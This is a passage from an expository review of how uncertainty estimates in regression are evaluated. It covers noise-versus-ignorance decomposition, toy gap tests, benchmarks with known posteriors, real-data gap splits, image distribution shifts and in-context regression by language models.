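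The thesis scores ignorance partly by AUROC, which on this task is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher ignorance estimate than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Of the 27 functions, 21 scored above 0.97, so AUROC hardly distinguishes them, although their plots differ a lot. Hardswish scored 0.991 with erratic predictions and greatly inflated bands, while the sigmoid scored 0.982 with smooth, moderate growth in uncertainty. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so multiplying them all by 100 would not change it.

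A second measure of ignorance, EUC, can be just as misleading. Its highest value, 0.97, was for a function whose plot clearly shows too little uncertainty where there are no data.

### When one estimate affects the other

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether networks keep the two estimates apart. They drew 1,000 points between 0 and 10 from the curve x sin(x), with noise that grows with x, and extended the test to x = 15. They compared four ways of getting several predictions:

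- Monte Carlo dropout
- DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of units
- an ensemble of five networks
- Flipout, a form of variational inference with independent Gaussian weights

Each method was trained once with the ordinary Gaussian loss and once with the reweighted loss, β-NLL. Switching to β-NLL also changed the ignorance estimates outside the training range, raising the ensemble's and lowering Flipout's. Dropout and DropConnect gave ignorance estimates that were too high among the training points, where 1,000 measurements leave little doubt about the curve.

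Under either loss, the noise estimate affects how strongly each point influences the fitted curve, and so how much the trained curves differ from one another. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori found this interaction unexpected, because noise is a property of the data and not of the model.

Flipout's estimates of epistemic uncertainty were close to zero in some tests, even for unfamiliar inputs. The paper attributes this to Flipout's variance-reduction technique. But Flipout was run with the prior disabled, which suggests another cause. Without the penalty for moving away from the prior, training can usually improve the fit by removing all randomness from the weights.

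They also call the noise estimates unreliable beyond x = 10. If the two noise components have a standard deviation of 0.3, the true noise rises from about 3.0 at x = 10 to 4.5 at x = 15. The ensemble and Flipout predicted constant noise there, while a single network predicted a further rise. But the training data contain no information about the noise beyond 10, so the single network's better prediction is probably luck, like the accurate mean prediction on the flattened cubic. A score for the noise estimate should exclude such inputs.

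The two uncertainties should be somewhat related. In the straight-line example with two measurements, raising the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.04 raises the variance of the line at x = 0 from 0.005 to 0.020, because noisier measurements give less information about the curve. A rise in both estimates is therefore not proof of leakage. To test for leakage, an experimenter has to know how closely the true quantities are related.

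### More data is only a partial check

Chan and colleagues also varied the number of training points, with the noise variance fixed at 0.01. They write that the true ignorance cannot be quantified explicitly, so they checked only whether the estimate falls as the dataset grows. It did for both their pair of networks and a Bayesian neural network they trained for comparison.

The last column of the table gives a rough lower limit for judging the size of the estimates. It is 0.01 divided by the number of points, which is the variance that would remain for someone who knew the exact shape of the sine and had to estimate only its vertical position.

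| Training points | Ignorance variance, pair of networks | Ignorance variance, Bayesian network | Only vertical position unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000192 | 0.091 | 0.000100 |
| 200 | 0.000022 | 0.071 | 0.000050 |
| 400 | 0.000012 | 0.050 | 0.000025 |
| 800 | 0.000002 | 0.012 | 0.000013 |

Both estimates of epistemic uncertainty fall as data points are added, so both pass a check on the direction of change, but they differ by a factor of about 470 at 100 points and several thousand at 800. From 200 points onwards, the estimate from the pair of networks is lower than the uncertainty that would remain if only the curve's vertical position were unknown, so it is almost certainly overconfident. The Bayesian network's estimate is still higher than its noise estimate with 800 points on a simple sine, which seems far too high.

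### Three candidates for the true ignorance

To score the size of an ignorance estimate, an experimenter needs a target. Wizgall and colleagues compare three, which differ in what they average over:

- **Own spread:** the variance of the curve under the model's own posterior.
- **Realised error:** the squared difference between the prediction and the one true curve.
- **Expected excess error:** the average squared difference between the prediction and every curve that is still plausible given the data.

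The third uses a reference posterior, which comes from the process that generated the data and not from the method under test. At any input, the average splits into

expected excess error = reference variance + (prediction − reference mean)²

The cross term vanishes, as in the law of total variance. Wizgall and colleagues call the last term the deployment gap, the part of the error that comes from the predictor and not from the shortage of data. Adding the noise variance gives the total, which they call posterior risk.

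The example with measurements at x = −1 and x = 1 shows how the targets differ. If a Gaussian process with length-scale 1 generated the curve and both measured outputs are 0, the reference posterior at x = 0 has mean 0 and variance 0.36.

| Case at x = 0 | Prediction | True height | Own spread | Realised error | Expected excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
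| Exact Gaussian process, lucky curve | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Straight-line model | 0 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Badly trained network, lucky curve | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.00 |

Own spread is misleading for the straight-line model, where it is close to zero because the model cannot represent a bend. A method that assumes too much would therefore appear to have almost no ignorance. Realised error is misleading on both lucky curves, where it is zero even though nothing in the data could have shown that the prediction was right.

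Expected excess error avoids both problems, but it depends on the prior, as any correct answer in a gap does, and it counts a predictor's mistakes as ignorance. In the last row, 0.64 of the total of 1.00 comes from bad training, and more data in the gap would not necessarily remove that part. Expected excess error is a sensible target for someone deciding whether to trust a prediction, but the reference variance is better for someone choosing where to measure next.

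The reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, another option, averages over the training sets that could have been drawn, whereas a reference posterior depends on the actual training set. The difference matters when that set has a gap by chance, since most other sets would have had points there.

In a toy problem, an experimenter can estimate the average expected excess error without calculating a posterior. They draw thousands of curves from the stated prior, take noisy measurements of each at x = −1 and x = 1, apply the method, and average its squared error at x = 0. For the exact Gaussian process the result is 0.36, which matches the epistemic uncertainty it reports. The straight-line model's predictions are nearly as good, so its error also averages 0.36, but it reports an epistemic uncertainty of 0.005. Averaging over many curves removes the effect of chance, which made the comparison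 on the flattened cubic unreliable.

### A benchmark with known posteriors

Wizgall and colleagues applied this idea to larger problems in 2026. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, each with 4 to 21 variables, and discarded the outputs. For each task, they drew a function from a known prior, added noise of a known size to produce the training outputs, and conditioned the same prior on those outputs. The resulting posterior is correct by construction, provided the calculation is accurate.

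The comparison uses three priors so that no method is tested only on functions that suit it. One is a Gaussian process, whose posterior can be computed exactly. Another is a sum of 200 regression trees, which gives functions with sudden jumps. The third is a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. The tree and network posteriors require sampling. For each task, every method is compared with 1,000 stored functions from the posterior at up to 1,500 test inputs.

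The noise was constant, rose steadily in one direction, was high in two separate regions, or differed between the two sides of a boundary. The training inputs either covered the whole input space or left out the outermost fifth of the data. Running each combination ten times gave 3,120 tasks.

They also checked the reference posteriors. For all three families, the coverage of the 90 percent intervals was within half a percentage point of 90 percent. Because the prior without any data would also pass this test, they confirmed that the posterior means followed the true functions closely. For the neural network, they replaced the 5 to 9 percent of runs in which the sampler had not converged.

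The 17 methods included Gaussian processes, boosted trees, deep ensembles, dropout, Laplace approximations and evidential networks. Each had to learn the noise, whereas the reference posterior was given it. The main score was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the inputs in the same order as the truth and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Two methods came closest to the known truth on both kinds of uncertainty. One uses two Gaussian processes, one for the curve and one for the logarithm of the noise variance. The other, a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a network's last hidden layer and adds an output for the noise. Across all methods, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for ignorance and from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise. Evidential networks were one of the two worst methods on ignorance.

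Methods did somewhat better when the prior resembled their own assumptions. Trees gained about four places in the ranking when trees had generated the functions, while Gaussian processes and neural networks gained about one with functions from their own priors. The three best and two worst methods for ignorance were the same under all three priors, so the result does not depend on one choice of prior.

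The ensembles' rank is tentative because they had only ten members, and larger ensembles might do noticeably better. Wizgall and colleagues note that the random error in a variance estimated from ten predictions limits the rank correlation to about 0.7, even if everything else is perfect. The limit is about 0.97 for the 128 predictions they drew from dropout networks.

The benchmark has two further limits for the toy test. Rank correlation ignores scale, so a method whose bands are ten times too wide everywhere could still score 1. Also, neither arrangement of the training inputs has a gap between two groups of data. The one with missing inputs tests extrapolation, so the results provide little evidence about in-between uncertainty.

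### What the estimates leave out

Every method's ignorance estimate followed the reference variance more closely than it followed the expected excess error. The methods partly captured the uncertainty that remains given the data, but missed the extra error from the predictor's bias. This is not surprising, because a method that could detect where its prediction differed from the reference mean could correct the prediction.

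One method fits a curve to 80 percent of the training data, then trains a second network to predict the curve's squared errors on the remaining 20 percent and subtracts a constant for the noise. It was one of the two worst methods, likely because it subtracts a constant even when the noise varies. Squared errors are larger in noisy regions, so that variation remains in the ignorance estimate.

All the methods agreed poorly with realised error. This is weak evidence against them, because even a perfect estimate of ignorance would agree poorly with the error measured against a single true curve. For example, at an input where the plausible heights have a variance of 0.36, the squared error for one curve may be anything from zero to well over 1.

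The known posteriors also allow a fair test for leakage. The true noise and the reference variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so a good method's two estimates should correlate about as strongly. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.36 for deep ensembles, which is slightly too low, and 0.57 for evidential networks. It reached 1.00 for boosted trees with evidential outputs, meaning their ignorance estimate ranked the inputs exactly as their noise estimate did. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that leakage, measured against the reference variance, is less severe than earlier work had suggested.

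Their results also show a drawback of natural parameters, one of the remedies for unstable training of Gaussian networks. In an ensemble of networks that used them, the correlation between the two uncertainty estimates rose from 0.36 to 0.53. With natural parameters, the predicted mean is one of the outputs multiplied by the predicted variance, so the same disagreement between networks over that output produces a larger disagreement about the curve where the predicted noise is high. They offer this only as a possible explanation, since the correlation did not rise for dropout.

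For neural networks, changing the hidden layers helped more. Ordinary training can give inputs from an unfamiliar region nearly the same features as the training points, so no output layer can distinguish them. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps keep the features of distant inputs apart. It raised the rank correlation with the expected excess error by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from one network's features, including the Laplace approximation, but made no difference for ensembles and dropout.

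### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different test

Many papers judge ignorance estimates by whether they can pick out unfamiliar inputs, which is what the AUROC on Noisy Sine measures. Wizgall and colleagues checked this substitute by training on white wines and using the ignorance estimates to recognise red ones. This ranked the methods in nearly the same order as the benchmark. But red wines lie so far from white ones in these data that a simple distance measure also separates them, with an AUROC of 0.98.

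They then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, and the agreement between the two rankings largely disappeared. Deep ensembles were now best, with an AUROC of 0.67, while the method with two Gaussian processes scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. A method's success therefore depends on the kind of unfamiliar input the experimenter picks, and one such task cannot replace a comparison with a known level of ignorance.

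### The choice of score changes the split

So far, the truth and the errors have been in squared units, but other proper scores give other measures of ignorance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* splits the expected score of any prediction into noise, which is the score the true distribution would get, and ignorance, which is the excess over that score. The true distribution is unknown in practice, so ensemble members stand in for it.

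With squared error, the noise part is the average predicted variance, as in the law of total variance. The ignorance part depends on what is used as the prediction. If the prediction is the ensemble's average, the ignorance part is the variance of the members' means. If the prediction is one randomly chosen member and another stands in for the truth, it is twice that variance, because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice their variance. In the earlier example of five networks in a gap, the ignorance would be 8 under the first convention and 16 under the second.

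A test with artificial posteriors shows a larger difference between scores. The predicted means are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the predicted variances between 1 and 2. Raising every predicted variance by 1 should increase the noise but not change the ignorance, because the members still disagree about the mean by the same amount. The ignorance stays the same under squared error, but under the logarithmic score it falls from 0.25 to 0.14 when calculated with the formula that compares pairs of members.

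The logarithmic result makes sense, because a given disagreement about the curve matters less when the outputs being predicted are noisier. But squared error is better for testing whether changing the noise affects the ignorance estimate, because the logarithmic measure changes with the noise even when the model behaves perfectly.

### Training on both answers

Synthetic data can also supply the correct answers during training. *Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) does this with prior-fitted networks, which are trained on a very large number of synthetic datasets. Such a network takes a whole dataset and a new input, and outputs a distribution for the new measurement in a single pass.

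Bergna and colleagues first prove that the ambiguity found in evidential regression is more general, because even a correct distribution for the next measurement does not determine how to divide its variance between noise and ignorance. The proof considers one input at a time, and they point out that assumptions linking different inputs can resolve the ambiguity. For example, if the curve is smooth, the scatter among measurements at nearby inputs must be mostly noise.

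In their method, the program that generates each synthetic dataset also supplies the noise-free height of the curve and the noise variance at the new input. One part of the network learns to predict a distribution for the noise-free height, and another learns to predict the logarithm of the noise variance. A third loss term penalizes the network when the two predictions combined predict the noisy output poorly.

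The network learns its uncertainty about the noise-free height from many examples, without receiving a target for that uncertainty. Suppose that the noise-free height at x = 0 is −4 in half of the synthetic datasets resembling the current one and +4 in the other half. The prediction with the lowest average loss then gives each value a probability of one half, so its variance is 16. With enough training, the predicted distribution for the height approaches the exact posterior under the synthetic prior.

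Bergna and colleagues used the ignorance estimate to decide which experiment to run next, and compared it with the total uncertainty from networks tuned on the same synthetic data without the extra answers. The gains were clearest on eight benchmarks for choosing a learning algorithm's settings, and smaller on five synthetic optimisation problems. These results suggest that the split is useful, but they do not measure how accurate it is.

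The noise estimate is biased when the noise level is uncertain, because the network learns the average logarithm of the variance. If variances of 1 and 17 are equally likely, the average variance is 9, but the network's optimal estimate is about 4.1. The ignorance estimate depends on the synthetic datasets, which serve as its prior.

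## Does a good toy result predict reliability on real data?

A good toy result is weak evidence that a method's uncertainty will be reliable on real data. A bad result is stronger evidence against the method, although a method that fails in a shallow network may still work in a deep one.

In a good toy result, the uncertainty band widens where there are no data. To infer that the same method will flag unfamiliar inputs in a real task, we have to assume that it behaves the same way in a much larger network, that unfamiliar real inputs resemble an empty interval, and that the band grows about as much as the errors do. Inferring from a bad toy result that a method will also do badly on real data requires only the assumption that a method that cannot handle one input and 20 points will not do better on a harder problem.

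Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of methods that are reliable on real data would pass the toy test, and that 60% of unreliable ones would also pass because the test is easy. Passing then multiplies the odds that a method is reliable by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, while failing divides them by 0.4/0.1 = 4. More generally, failing is more informative than passing whenever the two pass rates add up to more than 100%.

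The figure of nine in ten is open to dispute. Farquhar and colleagues expect mean-field inference to work better in deep networks than in the small networks used in toy tests. If they are right, a method can fail the toy test and still be useful.

### Gaps cut into real tables

In 2019, Foong and colleagues built a close counterpart of the toy gap from nine real regression datasets in the public collection of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). For each input variable in turn, they sorted the rows by that variable, held back the middle third for testing, and trained on the outer two thirds. A dataset with eight inputs gives eight tests. They chose each method's settings using a tenth of the training rows, so results in the gap could not influence the tuning.

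The table shows average test log-likelihoods (higher is better) on two of the datasets, for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. The energy data describe the heating needs of buildings, and the naval data describe a ship's propulsion system. "Ordinary training" means one setting of the weights and a constant noise level.

| Method | Energy, random test rows | Energy, gap | Naval, random test rows | Naval, gap |
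|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −1.12 | −104.53 | 5.48 | −260.25 |
| Mean-field variational inference | −0.82 | −100.16 | 5.79 | −385.33 |
| Variational inference, correlated weights | −1.76 | −9.22 | 3.37 | 2.18 |
| Laplace, sampled | −2.77 | −14.08 | 3.19 | 2.20 |
| Laplace, linearised | −0.82 | −6.49 | 6.40 | −15.66 |

Ordinary training and mean-field inference, whose predicted uncertainty does not grow in the toy gap, failed badly in these real gaps. On random test rows from the naval dataset, ordinary training's score corresponds to a typical error of about 0.001. In the gap, its score was −260. If the network's predicted error was the same there, its predictions typically missed by about 23 times that amount. The usual test on random rows did not reveal this problem, since mean-field inference and linearised Laplace had the same score on the energy dataset.

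The results for variational inference with correlated weights are the best evidence that the toy diagnosis also applies to real data. This method has the same objective as mean-field inference and differs mainly in letting the weights vary together, and it avoided the worst failures on both datasets.

Linearised Laplace did well only relative to other methods, since its naval score fell by 22. The two best naval scores in the gap came from variational inference with correlated weights and from sampled Laplace, whose band had filled the whole plot in the toy experiment. These two methods also had the lowest scores on random test rows. Very wide bands protect against very low scores in a gap, so a gap score is informative only alongside a score on random test rows.

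A second hidden layer raised mean-field inference's gap score on the naval dataset from −385 to −206 with tanh units and from −1,962 to −1,119 with ReLU units, but these scores are still far too low. Two layers are still few, so this result doesn't settle the dispute about deep networks.

### When a gap does no harm

On three other datasets, the choice of method hardly mattered. For power-plant output, protein structure and wine quality, ordinary training, mean-field inference and linearised Laplace scored within 0.01 of one another in the gap.

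An obvious explanation is that a gap matters only if the variable predicts the output. If it does not, removing the middle third of its values does not make the output harder to predict, and a method without an ignorance term does as well as the rest. The energy results fit this explanation. The standard error of ordinary training's gap score was 61.60, more than half the score itself. With eight inputs in the dataset, two or three disastrous splits among otherwise normal ones would give a standard error of about that size.

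Large noise can also hide the effect of a gap. The wine scores correspond to typical errors of about 0.6 points on the tasters' quality scale, with or without the gap. A moderate extra error in the curve would add little to that.

Lorsung later measured typical errors inside and outside the gap on some of these splits. Superplasticizer is an additive in concrete, and the Froude number describes a hull's speed relative to its length.

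| Variable with the gap | Ensemble, outside | Ensemble, inside | Dropout, outside | Dropout, inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superplasticizer (concrete) | 4.44 | 7.49 | 4.80 | 7.93 |
| Cement (concrete) | 5.06 | 6.10 | 5.09 | 7.27 |
| Rooms per home (Boston house prices) | 2.78 | 3.04 | 3.45 | 3.17 |
| Froude number (yacht drag) | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 6.78 |

The yacht results complicate the explanation. Drag depends strongly on the Froude number, yet the ensemble's errors were smaller inside the gap than outside it. Drag rises most steeply at high speeds, which lie outside the gap, and the gap itself was apparently easy to interpolate across. The dropout network still did so badly. So a gap does harm only if its variable is predictive, but the harm also depends on how the method interpolates across the gap.

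It is less clear whether a good method should give higher uncertainty in a gap along an irrelevant variable. The data on either side can show that the output is the same for low and high values of that variable, but not that it stays the same in between. In one of Lorsung's examples, the output was the cube of one input and did not depend on a second. A Gaussian process with a general-purpose kernel gave higher uncertainty wherever data were missing. With a kernel that encoded that the second input was irrelevant, its uncertainty stayed constant along that input. Each result is correct for its prior, as in the one-dimensional gap.

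### "Between" with more than one input

Adding a single input variable can change which methods look good. Lorsung placed training points at distances between 1 and 2 from the origin, leaving the middle empty. This gives two intervals on a line, a ring in a plane and a thick shell in three dimensions. The output was the distance from the origin, with almost no noise. Lorsung used 50 training points in one dimension, 200 in two and 500 in three, then measured each method's uncertainty along rays from the centre and averaged it at each distance.

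In one dimension, every method except Monte Carlo dropout closely matched a Gaussian process. In two dimensions, the ensembles overestimated the uncertainty, while a standard neural linear model became far too confident, even where there were no data. A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process also became too confident, although a close relative of it was one of the two best methods in the 2026 benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues. The differences were even larger in three dimensions. Only one method still matched the Gaussian process, and Lorsung had helped to develop it, so its success needs independent confirmation. The other methods' failures still show that a method that does well with one input may do badly with two.

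The word "between" also has no obvious meaning when there are many inputs. If the range of each input is divided into thirds, one input gives three cells, and an empty middle cell is a gap. Eight inputs give 3⁸ = 6,561 cells, and 1,000 data points can occupy at most about 15 percent of them. A new input can easily fall into an empty cell without being unusual in any single variable. A method that reported high uncertainty in every empty cell would therefore do so for many ordinary inputs.

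Changes in real data also tend to affect many variables at once, so *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) splits its house price, concrete and wine datasets using all the numerical inputs together. A clustering algorithm divides each dataset into two groups of similar rows, and the more spread-out group supplies most of the training data. This is more like encountering a new kind of building or wine than like removing the middle of one variable's range, and nobody has to choose a variable. But the second group may have training data on only one side of it, in which case the split tests extrapolation rather than in-between uncertainty.

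### From a sine curve to street scenes

*Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2019) compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on a toy regression task and on two driving tasks, where each input is an image with thousands of values.

The toy data were 1,000 points from a sine curve between −3 and 3, with noise that grew from left to right. The researchers scored each method by the KL divergence between its predictions and those of HMC over the range from −7 to 7. More than half of that range lies outside the data, but the data have no interior gap. Ensembles came closer to HMC than dropout did.

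In one driving task, a network turns a camera image and sparse laser readings into a full map of distances. In the other, another network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sidewalk and so on. The researchers trained both networks only on computer-generated images and tested them on real ones. Part of the street-scene network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so it had some prior exposure to real images. For the distances, they compared the stated and actual coverage of prediction intervals at 100 confidence levels. Adding ensemble members steadily improved calibration, while drawing more dropout samples made it worse. On the street scenes, as the ensembles grew, they went from clearly overconfident to slightly too cautious, while dropout stayed somewhat overconfident.

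The better of the two methods on the toy task was therefore also the better one on both real tasks. This is encouraging, but a random guess between two methods would also be right half of the time. The comparison included two approximate sampling methods only on the toy task, so it could not test whether a ranking of more than two methods holds on the driving tasks.

The toy ranking itself depended on the training procedure. Ensembles beat both sampling methods when trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. With simpler forms of gradient descent, the sampling methods did better, but they had trained 256 times as long as each ensemble member. When the researchers reduced this to 64 times, ensembles led again. Seeing only one of these comparisons could lead a reader to the wrong conclusion about the methods.

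### A gap in a set of images

Four years later, the same group reproduced the gap in image data. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tested ten methods on 12 image datasets. One task is to count the cells in an artificial microscope picture. In the version with a gap, the training pictures contain either at most 50 cells or at least 150, while the test pictures contain from 1 to 200. Another task is to estimate the angle of a chair, between 0 and 90 degrees, after training without the angles from 30 to 60.

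These gaps are in the output, whereas a toy gap is in the input. But they also leave a gap in the input, because a picture with 100 cells looks different from one with 30 or 170.

The researchers first adjusted every method's 90 percent intervals to cover exactly 90 percent of validation images from the training range, so the noise scale was right before the test began. Some methods could also reject an image instead of making a prediction. The most successful of these fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the features in the network's last layers and rejected any image whose features were rare among the training images. At the threshold used, about 5 percent of images similar to the training images would be rejected.

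The table shows how many test outputs fell inside the 90 percent intervals. The first method is direct regression with one interval width for all images, and the second is an ensemble of five Gaussian networks. The last two columns describe a single Gaussian network that could abstain from predicting, and its coverage includes only the images for which it made a prediction.

| Dataset | Change from training to test | Direct regression | Ensemble | With refusals | Share answered |
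|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | None | 91% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| Cells with gap | Counts from 50 to 150 appear | 64% | 71% | 89% | 49% |
| Chairs with gap | Angles from 30° to 60° appear | 66% | 73% | 91% | 65% |
| Brain tumours | Other scans, similar source | 89% | 87% | 88% | 97% |
| Wealth from satellite images | Other African countries | 87% | 87% | 85% | 94% |
| Heart volume | Relaxed instead of contracted hearts | 60% | 80% | 75% | 71% |
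| Skin lesions | Australia instead of Austria | 71% | 82% | 82% | 85% |
| Cell nuclei in tissue | Other hospitals | 84% | 55% | 60% | 91% |
| Buildings from the air | Rural Austria instead of US cities | 64% | 81% | 77% | 65% |

The averages for the two gap datasets understate the problem, because many test images came from the range seen in training. About half of the cell counts lie in the gap. If the ensemble covered 90 percent of the other half, it covered about 51 percent inside the gap. For direct regression on the chairs, the same calculation gives about 18 percent.

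Ensembles usually become less certain in a toy gap, but their disagreement was a poor warning sign here. Gustafsson and colleagues also had the ensemble reject images on which its members' predictions differed unusually strongly. It still made predictions for 91 percent of the cell test images, so it rejected only about one in eight from the gap, compared with roughly six in ten for the chairs. The same method therefore gave very different results on two sets of artificial images with the same kind of gap.

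Rejecting images with rare features worked almost perfectly on the artificial datasets. The network made predictions for about as many images as lay outside the gap, and its intervals for those images were right. Most of this benefit disappeared on the real datasets. For heart volume, the network rejected 29 percent of the images, but coverage rose only from 73 to 75 percent. It evidently flagged some images as unusual, but not the ones on which its intervals failed. The researchers could not explain the difference and suggested that real images may need a better model of which inputs are typical.

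This is the most direct evidence on the question, because the same method, network and score were used in both the gap test and the tests on real changes. The method passed a clean gap test but failed on several real changes, which are rarely gaps. The usual order of the methods was also reversed on the tissue images, where direct regression with a constant interval covered 84 percent and the ensemble covered 55 percent.

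### Accurate inference on shifted inputs

HMC passes the toy test almost by definition, since it serves as the reference, so its behaviour on unfamiliar real inputs is a good test of whether toy success carries over to real data. Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks sampled with long HMC runs did better than standard training on ordinary test images, but surprisingly badly when the images came from a different source or contained corruptions such as added noise.

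A 2021 follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, attributes this to directions in which the training inputs never vary. Suppose the model is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ is 0 in every training example. The data then contain no information about w₂, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If the prior variance is 1 and a new example has x₂ = 3, the variance of the prediction rises by 3² = 9. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets w₂ to zero, so x₂ has no effect on the prediction.

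On a toy plot, the extra variance would look like success because the model's uncertainty grows away from its data. In real data, x₂ may be a corner pixel that is black in every training image and irrelevant to the answer. Noise in the picture then changes the prediction through this pixel. In a network with hidden layers, the random weights also disturb the features computed from the useful pixels, so accuracy falls and the error band gets worse. Many approximations that need less compute avoid the problem because they keep the weights on such pixels close to zero. Most of this evidence comes from classification, but the argument about the weights applies equally to regression.

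### Tuning and unknown noise

When researchers can see the right answer, as on a toy problem, they can adjust a method until it matches. The 2019 image study tried several dropout rates in its toy comparison with HMC and kept the one that performed best. The study reported this openly, and the tuning gave dropout a fair chance, but nobody can choose a rate this way without an HMC run to compare with.

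Lorsung made the uncertainty band in the gap narrower or wider at will by adding artificial points there while training the features. This is useful for someone who knows something about the gap, but it also means that a band of the expected width may reflect only the author's expectation. The UCI gap splits avoid this because the tuning data contain no rows from the gap, and the 2023 image study used the same settings for all its datasets.

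Real noise may also differ in shape from toy noise, which is nearly always Gaussian. With Gaussian noise, a band of three standard deviations either side of the mean misses 0.27 percent of measurements. If the noise instead follows an exponential distribution, as waiting times often do, it has a long tail on one side. The same band then misses 1.8 percent of measurements, almost seven times as many, all on that side. A network can therefore estimate the mean and standard deviation perfectly and still give a band that misses too often.

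The true noise level is also unknown on real data, so an experimenter can usually score only the total uncertainty. If intervals miss too many of the measured values for images from a new hospital, the fitted function may be wrong for those images, or the hospital's measurements may be noisier. Coverage alone does not distinguish these cases, although more training images from that hospital would help much more in the first.

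### Regression data in a prompt

A language model can do regression without being trained on the data. The user puts pairs of x and y in the prompt, followed by a new x, and the model predicts y. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, used this method to run toy tests on language models, including one with gaps in the data. This was difficult because nobody can draw curves from the model's posterior, if it has one.

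They got around this with an imagined measurement. The language model predicts an output at an input near the one of interest, and the software adds this invented pair to the prompt. The model then predicts the output of interest again. The average variance of these new predictions is the noise estimate, and the rest of the original variance is the ignorance estimate. If the model behaves like a consistent Bayesian, an extra measurement can remove some or all of the ignorance but none of the noise, so the method never underestimates the noise or overestimates the ignorance.

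The estimate of ignorance can be much too low, especially where the noise is large compared with the ignorance. In a Gaussian model with a noise variance of 9 and an ignorance variance of 8, one measurement at the same input would reduce the ignorance variance to 8 × 9/17 = 4.2. The method would then estimate a noise variance of 13.2 and an ignorance variance of only 3.8. If the ignorance variance were 1 instead of 8, the method would estimate it as 0.1.

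Language models also violate the assumption of consistency, because their predictions can depend on the order of the examples. Jayasekera and colleagues averaged over shuffled orders and discarded imagined inputs that changed the overall prediction too much. They note that this makes the model only approximately Bayesian.

The toy plots looked right. On data with gaps and varying noise, the ignorance estimate was low near the examples and grew with distance from them, and the noise estimate was higher where the data were noisier. Because the plots were judged by eye, they are better evidence that the estimates rise and fall in the right places than that their sizes are correct.

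The split had some practical value in a game with five buttons, each with a fixed chance of a reward. When the best button gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the others 60 percent, exploration guided by the ignorance estimate lost an average of 0.050 per round compared with always pressing the best button, while exploration guided by total uncertainty lost 0.076. When the chances were 70 and 50 percent, total uncertainty gave the smaller average loss, 0.035 against 0.068, but its worst runs were worse.

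Results on real questions were more mixed. The researchers put 15 yes-or-no questions from one collection into the prompt and checked whether the model was more uncertain about questions from another. They used three collections, covering general reading, reasoning over several documents, and medical research. The ignorance estimate separated familiar from unfamiliar questions better than total uncertainty did in four of the six ordered pairs of collections. But its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, and in three pairs it was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that the collections may not differ enough for a fair test. The main experiments used a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, and much stronger models may behave differently.
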